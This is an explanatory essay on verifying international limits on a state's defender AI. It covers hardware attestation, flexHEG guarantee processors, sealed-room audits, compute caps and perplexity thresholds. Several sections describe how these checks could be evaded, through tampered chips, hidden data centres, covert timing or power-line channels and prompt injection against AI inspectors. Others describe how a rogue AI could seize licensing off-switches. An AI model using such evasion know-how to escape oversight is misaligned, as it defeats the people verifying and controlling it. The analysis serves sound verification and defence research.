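An inspection under either proposal could have confirmed that the cells held interceptors and no Tomahawks on a given day. It might also have shown that the control equipment for Tomahawks was missing, if the two sides had agreed to let inspectors look for it. It could not have shown that the launcher was incapable of firing a Tomahawk, or that none would be delivered the following week.

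The offer failed for reasons that had little to do with any of this. According to *The US and NATO respond to the Kremlin's demands* (Rodkiewicz, 2022), the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, found the American and NATO replies unsatisfactory on Russia's main demands, such as an end to NATO's expansion, but saw "seeds of rationality in secondary matters". On 17 February the Russian Foreign Ministry said in its *Press release on submitting a written reaction to the US response* (2022) that it was "possible to consider" the American version, but mentioned only "some facilities" in European Russia. The ministry would discuss arms control only as part of the whole package. It also dismissed Western ideas for more openness about military exercises as a way of "X-raying" the Russian forces. A week later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States withdrew from the talks.

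So nobody found out whether inspections would have calmed the dispute. In 2019 the Federation of American Scientists suspected that no amount of openness would satisfy Putin, because his real objection seemed to be to missile defences in Europe, regardless of what the launchers could fire. If that is right, the Tomahawk question was partly a pretext, though still a good one, because the United States had no convincing way to answer it.

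### The launcher comes ashore openly

Since then the United States has openly built land-based Tomahawk launchers. The Army's Typhon uses a variant of the Mk 41, and the Mk 70 puts one in a shipping container. Liang reports that Russia named both in August 2025, when it ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles. In September 2026 Russia protested again, after American media reported that the United States had delivered Mk 41-style launchers to Norway. According to Reuters' *Russia slams US dispatch of missile system to Norway* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry said that missiles fired from them could reach Moscow and that the deployment sites would become targets in a war.

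Poland, which hosts one of the two disputed sites, now wants its own Tomahawks. Its defence minister said in November 2026 that the Pentagon had recommended the sale, and the US Congress could consider it in early 2027. Aviation Week's *Poland Seeking Typhon System For Tomahawks* says Poland is seeking the Typhon launcher, while Militarnyi's *Poland Seeks to Acquire American Tomahawk Cruise Missiles* (2026) reports that it has not specified a type.

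If the sale goes ahead, the 2022 offer will be worth much less to Russia. Poland would have missiles and control equipment elsewhere of the kind Redzikowo was supposed to lack, so converting the site might take less time. Russia would also have less reason to care whether the site was converted, since Tomahawks on Polish trucks could hit the same targets.

### Breakout time when the limit is in code

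Software was only one of the limits on Aegis Ashore. To turn Deveselu into a cruise-missile base, the United States would have had to change the programs, install the missing hardware and bring in the missiles. The last two steps require people and vehicles, which someone might have noticed. Each Tomahawk would also have taken a cell from an SM-3 interceptor. The gain would have been small, because two fixed sites with 24 cells each would have added at most 48 Tomahawks to the far larger number the navy already carried at sea.

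A defender AI has fewer of these obstacles. State A's accelerators can run an attack as well as a defence, and the skills for both may be in the same model weights. If only a permission setting keeps the AI on A's own networks, A can lift that limit without anything being delivered. State B's inspectors could confirm that the setting matches A's description, and A could change it the next day. The breakout time of a software limit is roughly the time an authorised person needs to change the software, plus any preparation the new use requires.

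A limit on attack need not weaken a defence. A ban on Tomahawks at Deveselu, for example, would not have reduced the number of interceptors there. If a software limit did get in the way when a rogue AI attacked, A could loosen it quickly. That makes the limit tolerable for A, but it also worries B.

### Can repeated visits make up for it?

One reply is that B should inspect often and at short notice, so that A never knows when it is safe to cheat. The INF Treaty provided for short-notice inspections, but only until 2001, well before the dispute over Aegis Ashore.

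A simple model shows how far this helps. Suppose inspectors arrive at random, on average r times a year, and always notice a breach that is under way. If A keeps the breach going for t years, the chance of catching it is

1 − e^(−rt)

With twelve visits a year, a breach that lasts six months is almost certain to be caught. The chance of detection is about 21 percent for a breach that lasts a week, about 3 percent for one that lasts a day, and about one in 700 for one that lasts an hour.

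Visits are therefore good at preventing lasting misuse. This matters because a serious cyberattack often takes weeks of exploring the target's networks, and A would be rash to rely on an attack mode it had never rehearsed. Each rehearsal gives the inspectors another chance to catch it. A could rehearse on hidden chips instead, but it would then have to build and conceal them, which is costly.

But the model favors B by assuming that inspectors catch whatever was happening when they set out. A crew would struggle to unload a launcher full of Tomahawks between the notice and the inspectors' arrival, whereas an engineer could restore a permission as they arrived. For a limit held in code, the notice has to be shorter than the time needed to put the code back, and no human visit is that quick. B would need a record of what the chips ran between visits that A could not rewrite, which is what hardware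 attestation is supposed to provide.

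## Chips that report on themselves: hardware attestation and flexHEG

Attestation would let State B check the software on State A's chips remotely, every few minutes if it wanted. Nvidia already builds part of the technology into its H100 accelerator, mainly so that customers can run confidential work on rented machines. A rival state is much harder to satisfy than a cloud customer, because B has to worry about who made the chip and what A's engineers could do to it in a building that A controls.

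### How a chip proves what it is running

A typical exchange has five steps.

1. While making the chip, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in it. The chip can sign messages with this key but should never release it.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. The fingerprint is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one character.
3. B sends the chip a random number that it has not used before.
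4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprint together and sends them back.
5. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, which vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. It then compares the fingerprint with that of the software A promised to run.

The random number stops A from recording an accurate reply on Monday and resending it on Tuesday, when the chip is running something else. A could also try to load the approved software, collect the signed reply and then alter the program. To prevent this, chips can do sensitive work in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that shields code and data even from the machine's owner. In the H100's version, Nvidia fuses the keys onto the chip, the chip checks the signature on its basic software at start-up, and a protected environment on the server's main processor checks the resulting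 reports (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

A valid reply proves that a particular chip has loaded a particular program, but not what the program will do. A's defender is mostly a file of model weights, and a matching fingerprint shows only that the file is the same one B saw before. The fingerprint would match even if the model would attack B's networks when told to. The reply also covers only one chip, so all 10,000 declared accelerators could return valid replies while another 30,000 ran undeclared in a warehouse.

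Existing products have narrower limits too. Petrie and Aarne (2025) reported in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Nvidia's early version worked only within a single server, and that Nvidia did not claim it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. A year later Ansari still thought it suited small jobs on one accelerator better than training runs spread over thousands. Researchers with physical access have broken commercial secure hardware, and A has unlimited access to its own data centre. Petrie and Aarne think the existing technology may be good enough for a government checking its own companies, which would struggle to hide a large effort to defeat it. They see it as a stopgap for checks between states, preferably backed up by seals, extra sensors and intelligence agencies.

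The manufacturer's certificate is a different kind of weak point. If A's government pressured the manufacturer into certifying a key stored on an ordinary computer, that computer could sign any fingerprint A chose, and B could not tell it from a real accelerator. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that rival states are unlikely to trust commercial suppliers to resist pressure from foreign governments, let alone their own.

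### A second processor in a sealed box

FlexHEG adds hardware meant to address both tampering and distrust of the manufacturer. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports for the British research agency ARIA. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a sealed enclosure with an additional chip called the guarantee processor. Data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in and out, so it could record what the AI chips did, sign statements about their activity and, in some configurations, stop them.

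The guarantee processor can be small and simple, and its developers would publish the design, so outsiders could examine it far more thoroughly than a commercial accelerator full of trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for it is the network card that connects each server to the rest of the cluster, because some data-centre owners already replace this part with their own version.

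The enclosure protects both chips. If someone opens it, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign valid statements. A stronger version also destroys the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

Such a box must release up to 1,200 watts of heat from each Nvidia B200 chip without giving attackers a way in. Every repair inside it is also an opportunity to tamper, and hardware fails often in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Engineers could seal in spare chips and leave the broken ones in place, but this works better with some network layouts than others. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably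 defeat the best enclosures available today, though they can't say at what cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists resistance to well-funded attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem.

FlexHEG would use a declared compute graph to show what a chip did with its software. The developer declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers or sending the result to another chip, and these declarations form a map of the whole computation. The guarantee processor then repeats a random sample of the operations and compares the answers. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one operation in 192 at random, a developer who misreported 1,000 operations would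 have about a 0.5 percent chance of going undetected. This estimate assumes that the guarantee processor reads the accelerator's true data, and its designers haven't yet worked out how to ensure that.

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might add a gigabyte of records to the map every second, so the devices would have to summarise them as they went. Software could then test the summaries against agreed rules, for example by checking whether any training was taking place.

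No such test can determine the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a chip that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, which cannot determine whether its owner means to repair or exploit them. The same limit applies to a defender AI. FlexHEG might show that A's chips ran only a model that B had examined, with its safeguards switched on, but it could not certify that a particular scan was defensive.

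### Who can change the rules, and when the hardware could be ready

The rules would have to change as AI changes, and whoever can change them has power over the chips. FlexHEG devices would accept new software only if enough members of an agreed group of states had signed it. If four of five signatures were required, it would take two states to block a change. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect each major power to insist on a veto.

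Every version of the software would also expire, perhaps after three months, so that nobody could keep using old rules. A state could then refuse to sign anything and wait for everyone's chips to lock, so Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the current version. They warn against making extensions too easy. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

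Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, but in April 2026 Ansari still classed it as needing research. Petrie and Aarne estimated that deployment could happen within two to four years if engineers could easily add the parts to existing accelerators. If manufacturers had to build the parts in, redesigning the leading chips would take one to four years, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development. If such a redesign started in December 2026, the new chips would replace the old ones between 2030 and 2034. Any defender AI that a state builds before then will need a cruder form of proof.

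### How rivals might come to trust the device

Aarne and Petrie suggest several routes to a device that both sides would accept. The quickest is for experts from each side to review an existing design. But a subtle weakness can survive a review, and people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A joint design would make planting one harder, because each side's engineers would have to justify every choice to the other's. Joint design matters most for the enclosure, because mathematicians can prove some software and chip logic correct, but physical defences are much harder to verify this way.

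If the two blocs can't cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to a common specification, and every device would contain both. The device would lock whenever their outputs differed, so a backdoor in one processor would be useless without a matching one in the other. Other countries could trust the result too, unless they thought the blocs were colluding. Both blocs would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie propose putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

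A sound design is no help if the factory builds something else. Representatives of both blocs would therefore watch production and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If the sampling rate is p and someone has slipped in n compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This comes to 1 percent for ten compromised devices, 63 percent for 1,000, and above 99.99 percent for 10,000, which is enough to fill A's declared site. Sampling is therefore good at preventing A from freeing a whole cluster, but it is unlikely to find a handful of compromised devices. Random allocation would help, since A could not arrange to receive the compromised ones. Even so, a single compromised device might be enough to copy a protected model onto undeclared compute.

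The formula also assumes that the examiners recognise a compromised chip when they test it, which Cankaya doubts. Researchers have demonstrated sabotage that is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and in Cankaya's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

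### Doing without a shared chip

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, concludes that researchers should put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. In Cankaya's design, each side relies only on its own computers and a few parts simple enough for anyone to inspect.

Suppose B wants to check a sample of A's records, which network taps have helped to fix in advance. The records go into an isolated room at A's data centre with two sets of computers, one trusted by A and the other by B. Both sets run the same check, and a result leaves the room only if their results match. B's computer might still leak secrets along with its answer, so a glass splitter copies the outgoing light signal to A, which confirms that it carries only the agreed result. A then retransmits the signal with its own equipment to remove any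 message hidden in the timing, and another splitter lets B confirm that A has not changed the answer. Because the splitters are glass, they contain no software, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope.

This would suit a defender AI because A's confidential records, which would show where A's networks are weak, never leave the building, even in encrypted form. It would also work with the chips A already owns. Cankaya wants a system that states could install in weeks or months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

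The drawback of Cankaya's design is physical intrusion. Cameras, sensors and perhaps guards would have to watch the data centre all the time, or A could bypass the design by moving a cable. Petrie and colleagues accept that early FlexHEG devices would need occasional inspections too, so FlexHEG has less of an advantage here than its name suggests. Cankaya's design is also still a draft, published so that specialists could find the mistakes. But it answers distrust of the chip supply chain more convincingly than a better chip would, and it could be ready much sooner.

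Ansari relaxes the requirements in another way, arguing that hardware for AI agreements need not defeat every attack (tamper-proof) as long as attacks leave traces that an inspector will find (tamper-evident). The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with inspections, cameras and satellite images. These measures can't prevent diversion, but they make secret diversion risky. Cankaya explains why that may be enough. An open enemy can attack a system as often as it likes, whereas a state that wants to look honest is exposed the first time an attack fails visibly. A state may be able to open one sealed accelerator without leaving a trace, but doing so to thousands would be much riskier.

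The weakness of this standard is that B doesn't learn about a broken seal until somebody inspects it, and by then A may have used the altered chips for weeks. Petrie and Aarne mention a remedy in which every accelerator frequently sends a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. That would work against a state that wants to stay in the agreement, but a state that has decided to leave openly won't care about the evidence. Only a device that disables itself would stop that state from using the chips.

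### Reporting a breach or preventing it

Aarne and Petrie compare agreements under which compliance is only verified with agreements whose rules the chips enforce. Under a verification-only agreement, A could run anything on its flexHEG devices, but it would have to keep proving that it had followed the rules, and others would retaliate if the proofs stopped. Under enforced rules, the devices would block forbidden work.

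Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable than enforcement, even though enforced rules would still bind smuggled chips and prevent a state from withdrawing overnight. Their reason is what happens when each kind of agreement fails. If state B catches state A breaking a verification-only agreement, B can drop its own restraint at once. But if A secretly finds a way to free its chips from enforced rules, B's chips stay bound, and A could refuse to sign any update that would release them. B would then face an unrestricted rival while still restricted itself, and the mere possibility of this might stop states from joining.

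They support this with a simple model of two states in an AI race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. Let W be the value of winning an unrestricted race, d the chance that such a race ends in catastrophe for both, and q the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. Losing is worth 0, the same as catastrophe. A state does better by keeping the agreement if

W(1 − d)q < 1

Aarne and Petrie take W to be at most 1.5 and d to be at least 0.1. Cheating is then worthwhile only if q is above 0.74, and they expect quick detection to keep q much closer to 0.5.

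The result is very sensitive to W. If winning is worth 2, cheating is worthwhile once q passes 0.56. If winning is worth more than about 2.2, an even chance of it is enough, and even immediate detection would not save the agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that a state valuing territory and resources in proportion to their size would put W between 2 and 10. They also concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed, which makes cheating more attractive. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold for q would fall from 0.74 to 0.68. The model therefore supports fast detection but gives little reason to believe that any particular agreement would last.

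Aarne and Petrie think enforced rules would be better in one case, where a cheat could win or do catastrophic damage within hours, before anyone could respond. In 2025 they thought this implausible. It is less implausible for a defender AI than for a race to train better models, because A would already have the trained system and the chips, and could start a prepared attack as soon as the rules were removed.

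Petrie and colleagues describe a compromise that might suit the defender better. In a binding commitment, an owner locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed time and can't unlock them early. Suppose A made 90-day commitments and always renewed them with 30 days left. If A missed a renewal, B would have a month's warning before the limit expired. A limit held in code would then have a breakout time that B could measure, which Aegis Ashore's software limits lacked. But if a rogue AI attacked just after a renewal, A couldn't lift the limit for three months.

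### If a rogue AI reaches the off-switch

A mechanism that can stop forbidden computations can also stop permitted ones. The main example in flexHEG is the operating licence, a signed permit that the chip needs in order to run. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block a "stop" signal before it reached the chip. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because whoever controls the switch has leverage over every state that depends on the chips.

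A rogue AI that took over the licensing system would have the same leverage. It could stop A's defender by withholding new licences, without having to defeat it on the network. If licences lasted three months, A might have weeks to notice and repair the system, but daily licences, which would let B respond quickly to cheating, could leave A without a defender by the next day. All 10,000 accelerators would stop at about the same time, and so might the defenders of every other state that used the same system. The rogue's own chips would keep running if they had no such mechanism.

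Besides the licensing system, a rogue could attack the guarantee processors. If a device locks whenever its two processors disagree, the rogue has to corrupt only one to lock it. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a hidden flaw in flexHEG could let an attacker introduce small, unpredictable errors, much as the Stuxnet malware quietly damaged Iranian centrifuges. A defender that missed one intrusion in ten for no visible reason might help a rogue more than one that had plainly stopped working.

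Designers could reduce these risks. Three guarantee processors could settle disagreements by majority vote. A licence from any one of several states could be enough, so that a rogue would have to block all of them. The devices could also be permanently allowed to run the defender model that both sides had examined, even without a licence. That last safeguard would have a drawback for B, which could never withdraw the permission, even if the model later turned out to be good at attacking.

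A rogue that captured a verification-only system could forge or suppress reports to make A look like a cheat, which might be dangerous in a crisis, but it could not switch off A's defender. That is a strong reason to leave the power to disable out of the chips for this use, even though B would then learn of a breach only after it had begun.

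## Compute caps: counting and auditing what a defender runs

Attestation covers one chip at a time, but State B may worry more about how much computing State A has in total. A compute cap limits that total. It is meant to leave a defender AI with too little computing to do much damage, or train a stronger successor, before B notices.

### Chips, training and use

The simplest cap limits how many chips A owns. A agrees to have at most 10,000 accelerators, and B counts them. As with the launchers in the ABM Treaty, B needs to know what A has but not what A does with it. But A's hospitals, banks and software companies need accelerators too, so A would probably want the cap to cover only the defender's site. B would then have to make sure that the defender never ran anywhere else.

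A cap on training limits the number of operations that go into making a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training, along with dangerous AI research. Under this kind of cap, time matters as much as the number of chips. Suppose each of A's accelerators does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the site does

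4 × 10^14 × 86,400 × 10,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day

If A stopped defending its networks and used the whole site for training, it would reach 10^26 FLOP, a common threshold for regulating large models, in about 290 days. With the 30,000 extra chips that B suspects it has, it would take about 72 days.

A cap on running a model limits how much work the finished system does. This kind of cap matters most for a defender, because A has already trained the model. In one of Cankaya's worked examples, 200,000 accelerators running a very large model answer about 170 million requests a day. At that rate, A's site could answer about 8.5 million. Giving up half of A's chips would halve the number of files the defender could examine in a day, but also the number of targets it could attack.

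### What B has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates the computing that a state declares from the computing that it doesn't. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that the state's models and their outputs came from the computations it described, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to confirm that the state's known data centres run nothing beyond the declared work, and that the state is not hiding a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

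Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence for this. One is the security features built into AI chips. Two use separate equipment: network taps, which intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence agencies' work. In principle, a complete version of any layer could verify an agreement by itself, but if several are used together, A has to defeat them all at once.

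The layers can support each other. For example, B uses the power meter to estimate how much computing the site did, then compares that with the total work in A's records. If the records account for only 80 percent of the computing, B has reason to ask about the other 20 percent. A tap alone might miss that work if its results never left the building.

B can't install equipment at a hidden site without knowing where it is, so human sources matter more there. Building and running a data centre with 30,000 accelerators takes many workers, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

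Their report covers the use of thousands of chips for several months, a scale that suits a ban on training large models. A defender that turned to attack might need far fewer chips, and for only a few hours.

### One request under audit

Cankaya's design is for auditing a declared site. Suppose A's defender receives a request to examine a suspicious file from a ministry's server.

The request enters a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators over a monitored network link, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap copies all traffic on the link, including engineers' logins and unrelated files, without identifying which bytes belong to the request. It turns each batch of traffic into a short fingerprint (the cryptographic commitment) and sends only the fingerprints out of the building. A and B both store them, and A recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic to check that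 the tap sent nothing else. A also keeps this copy, with a list of what it claims each stretch contains.

Weeks later, B picks some fingerprints at random and challenges A to produce the traffic behind them. A can't alter the records first, because they would no longer match their fingerprints. A sends the records, and the settings needed to repeat the work, into the sealed room, where A's and B's own computers check them. Cankaya recommends adding at least one more set of computers, trusted by a third party. Each set rebuilds the request and runs the model on it again.

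Running a large model takes powerful chips, which neither side can fully inspect. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer therefore sends the powerful one the question but not the answer A claimed, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Software then checks the request against the rules, for example whether the chips were training a model or running one, and whether the model was the approved defender. If the computers all find no breach, B learns only which fingerprints passed. If they find a breach, B learns which fingerprints to ask about, but still doesn't see the ministry's file. B can also recheck old records with better software later, so A would have to hide any cheating from future tools too.

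All this depends on the monitored link being the only way in or out. A could try to send data by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them. That would be enough to stop A from smuggling out a new model, since a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years at one kilobit per second. But a page of attack instructions would take less than a minute, so the limit does much less to stop a defender that only needs to send commands.

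### How many checks are enough

B can't re-run everything, but checking a random sample of records is enough. The chance of finding at least one illicit record is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for sampling finished devices, where p is the share of records that are illicit and n is the number B checks. If 1 percent are illicit, 300 checks find at least one with about 95 percent probability. If 0.1 percent are illicit, B needs 3,000 checks for the same probability. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the site, which is why Cankaya thinks auditing can require few resources even for very large fleets.

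But a small percentage of A's requests can still be dangerous, because one percent of 8.5 million daily requests is 85,000. Suppose an attack on B's power grid takes 10,000 requests, all on one day. That is about 0.12 percent of that day's total, and 300 checks would have only a 30 percent chance of including at least one of them. With 3,000 checks the chance rises to 97 percent, but for an attack of 100 requests it is still less than 4 percent.

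Re-running 3,000 requests would add less than 0.04 percent to the site's work, or somewhat more if the re-runs were inefficient. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was done correctly and reveal nothing else about it, would remove the need for the sealed room. But they still take much more compute. By Cankaya's figures, one accelerator could produce about 11 proofs a day for a model this large, so 3,000 proofs would occupy about 280 chips, nearly 3 percent of A's site.

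The formula assumes that B's software can recognise any illicit record it checks. It is straightforward to confirm that A used the approved model, but much harder to judge whether a particular scan was defensive. Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to do some of this work. They would have to resist prompt injection, text written to manipulate an AI that reads it. A defender's records would contain many hostile files, so some of that text might come from the attackers the defender is fighting.

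### A cheat that wants to stay hidden

Cankaya's design assumes that A, if it cheats, will want to stay hidden. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such an opponent a covert adversary, and it will hold back if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If A would gain 20 from a secret attack but lose 100 if exposed, B would need only a little more than a 20 percent chance of catching the attack to deter A. The Kennedy administration used the same reasoning when it decided that eight to ten inspections a year might deter secret nuclear tests.

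One weakness, which Cankaya acknowledges, is that A could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise against it in private. It would then try only the tricks that had worked reliably. A more serious problem for a defender AI is that a state that has decided to go to war tomorrow no longer cares much whether an audit exposes it next week. Random checks should therefore be better at discouraging months of secret preparation than at preventing the attack itself.

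B also has to decide what a failed check means. If A can't produce the traffic behind a fingerprint, or produces traffic that doesn't match, it has failed outright. A re-run that gives a different answer is more ambiguous. A may have lied, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have a bug. The audit becomes much less useful if A can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if B treats every bug as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident American assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against being too quick to see violations.

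Suppose one honest record in 1,000 fails to reproduce and B checks 3,000 records a day. B would see about three failures a day even if A had done nothing wrong. If A added enough illicit requests to double the failure rate, B would expect six a day, but an honest A would also produce six or more by chance about one day in twelve. The difference would be obvious over a month (about 180 failures instead of 90), but the attack could be over by then.

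Cankaya proposes testing the system first, so that both sides know what ordinary faults look like, and agreeing on a series of steps for investigating any other faults. Each step would require A to disclose more, until the parties could attribute the failure to error or malice. That seems sensible for most AI systems, but a defender's records are so revealing that A might refuse the later steps even if it was innocent.

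### Can a re-run give the same answer?

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on whether a model's outputs can be reproduced. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits gets 1,000 when it adds 4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. A large model does billions of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together. The small differences that result can eventually change a word in the answer.

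One solution is to record whatever affects the rounding. Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact model weights, how the work is divided between chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and it is a single number, so it is easy to log. With this information, a different kind of computer can reproduce the original arithmetic and get an identical result. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a fairly small model, using software not built for speed.

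Another method, DiFR, tolerates small differences and tests whether the output is statistically consistent with the model A declared. It is efficient because the checker can process a finished answer in one pass instead of regenerating it word by word. According to Cankaya, it can detect the substitution of a more compressed version of the model. Exact reproduction has the advantage of leaving A no room to hide a message in small differences.

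Engineers have begun testing these methods on real hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps and DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks on H100 servers and publishes its findings, including failures. The hostile tests are probably more informative, because a method that reproduces honest work perfectly can still be easy to fool.

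### How close the tools are

Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expected a determined state could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published by the Oxford Martin School, is somewhat more optimistic. It concludes that, with a serious effort, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, and could check some agreements with existing hardware. The two assessments are compatible because both are conditional on work that nobody had yet done.

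Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper from the Safe AI Forum. They see room for the United States and China to cooperate, but don't say that any arrangement is ready. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding ones that both governments would accept will take more research, testing and talks with officials and companies. In the meantime, the researchers suggest joint research on verification that both sides can trust, and turning broad aims into specific claims that can be checked.

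The last suggestion would help with a defender. B can't check the claim that "our AI is defensive", but Amodo gives two examples of narrower claims that B might be able to check: that certain chips are only running models, not training them, and that the model they run is a specific one that has already passed agreed tests. Checking both would tell B much of what it wants to know about the declared site, but not what A asks the model to do.

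### Does a cap limit the danger?

Even a cap that B could verify perfectly would be of little use if a small amount of computing were enough to do great harm. Recent evidence on training is discouraging. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took much less. He also said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss some strong models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

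backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the worrying conclusion that computing outside any monitoring scheme might soon be enough to train dangerous systems, if it isn't already. Another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10^26. That is a fair caution, but it doesn't rescue the threshold, because McCandlish's statement also covers models that had pushed the frontier forward.

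Better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing, an effect that Epoch AI, a research institute, calls software efficiency. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, but IT之家 reports no yearly rate from him. The most recent indication of scale is a change in Anthropic's policy. The company called 10^26 FLOP a starting point for regulation when it supported California's AI safety bill SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP. This change is a policy judgement, not a measurement, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors.

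Even so, if a tenfold gain in efficiency meant that A needed only 10^25 FLOP to train a dangerous successor, its diverted site could do so in 29 days instead of 290. A hidden site with only 1,000 chips could do it in 290 days, and B would find 1,000 chips much harder to detect than 30,000. A and B could lower the cap regularly to keep up, but they would have to agree each time on how much efficiency had improved. The company with the best algorithms would have good commercial reasons not to tell them.

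A cap on the computing used to run a model also becomes less effective over time. If A's engineers found a way to answer each request with half the computing, 10,000 chips could do the work that needed 20,000 before. A could also replace the model with a more capable one that uses the same amount of computing.

Cankaya makes a more basic objection, that totals such as training FLOP, or the share of computing spent on training, are weak evidence of whether a state is following detailed rules. A's daily total could be the same whether the defender was protecting A's networks or attacking B's. Cankaya therefore considers counting operations insufficient and wants evidence about every individual piece of work.

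A compute cap limits how many targets A could attack at once and prevents A from quickly training a much larger model at the declared site. It is poor protection against one careful attack on one important target. The main drawback for A is that a rogue AI with more compute might outgrow the defender.

### Limiting ability instead

If compute is an unreliable guide to ability, an agreement could try to limit ability directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that AI developers should compare their models' ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

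A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, which is near zero when p is close to 1. The average loss over a large amount of text the model has not seen is its log-perplexity, which researchers also call pretraining loss, and a lower value means better predictions.

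Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

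A perplexity limit has an advantage over a compute cap when algorithms improve. If a developer can train an equally good predictor with a tenth of the computing, the limit still applies at the same level of predictive ability. For this reason, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

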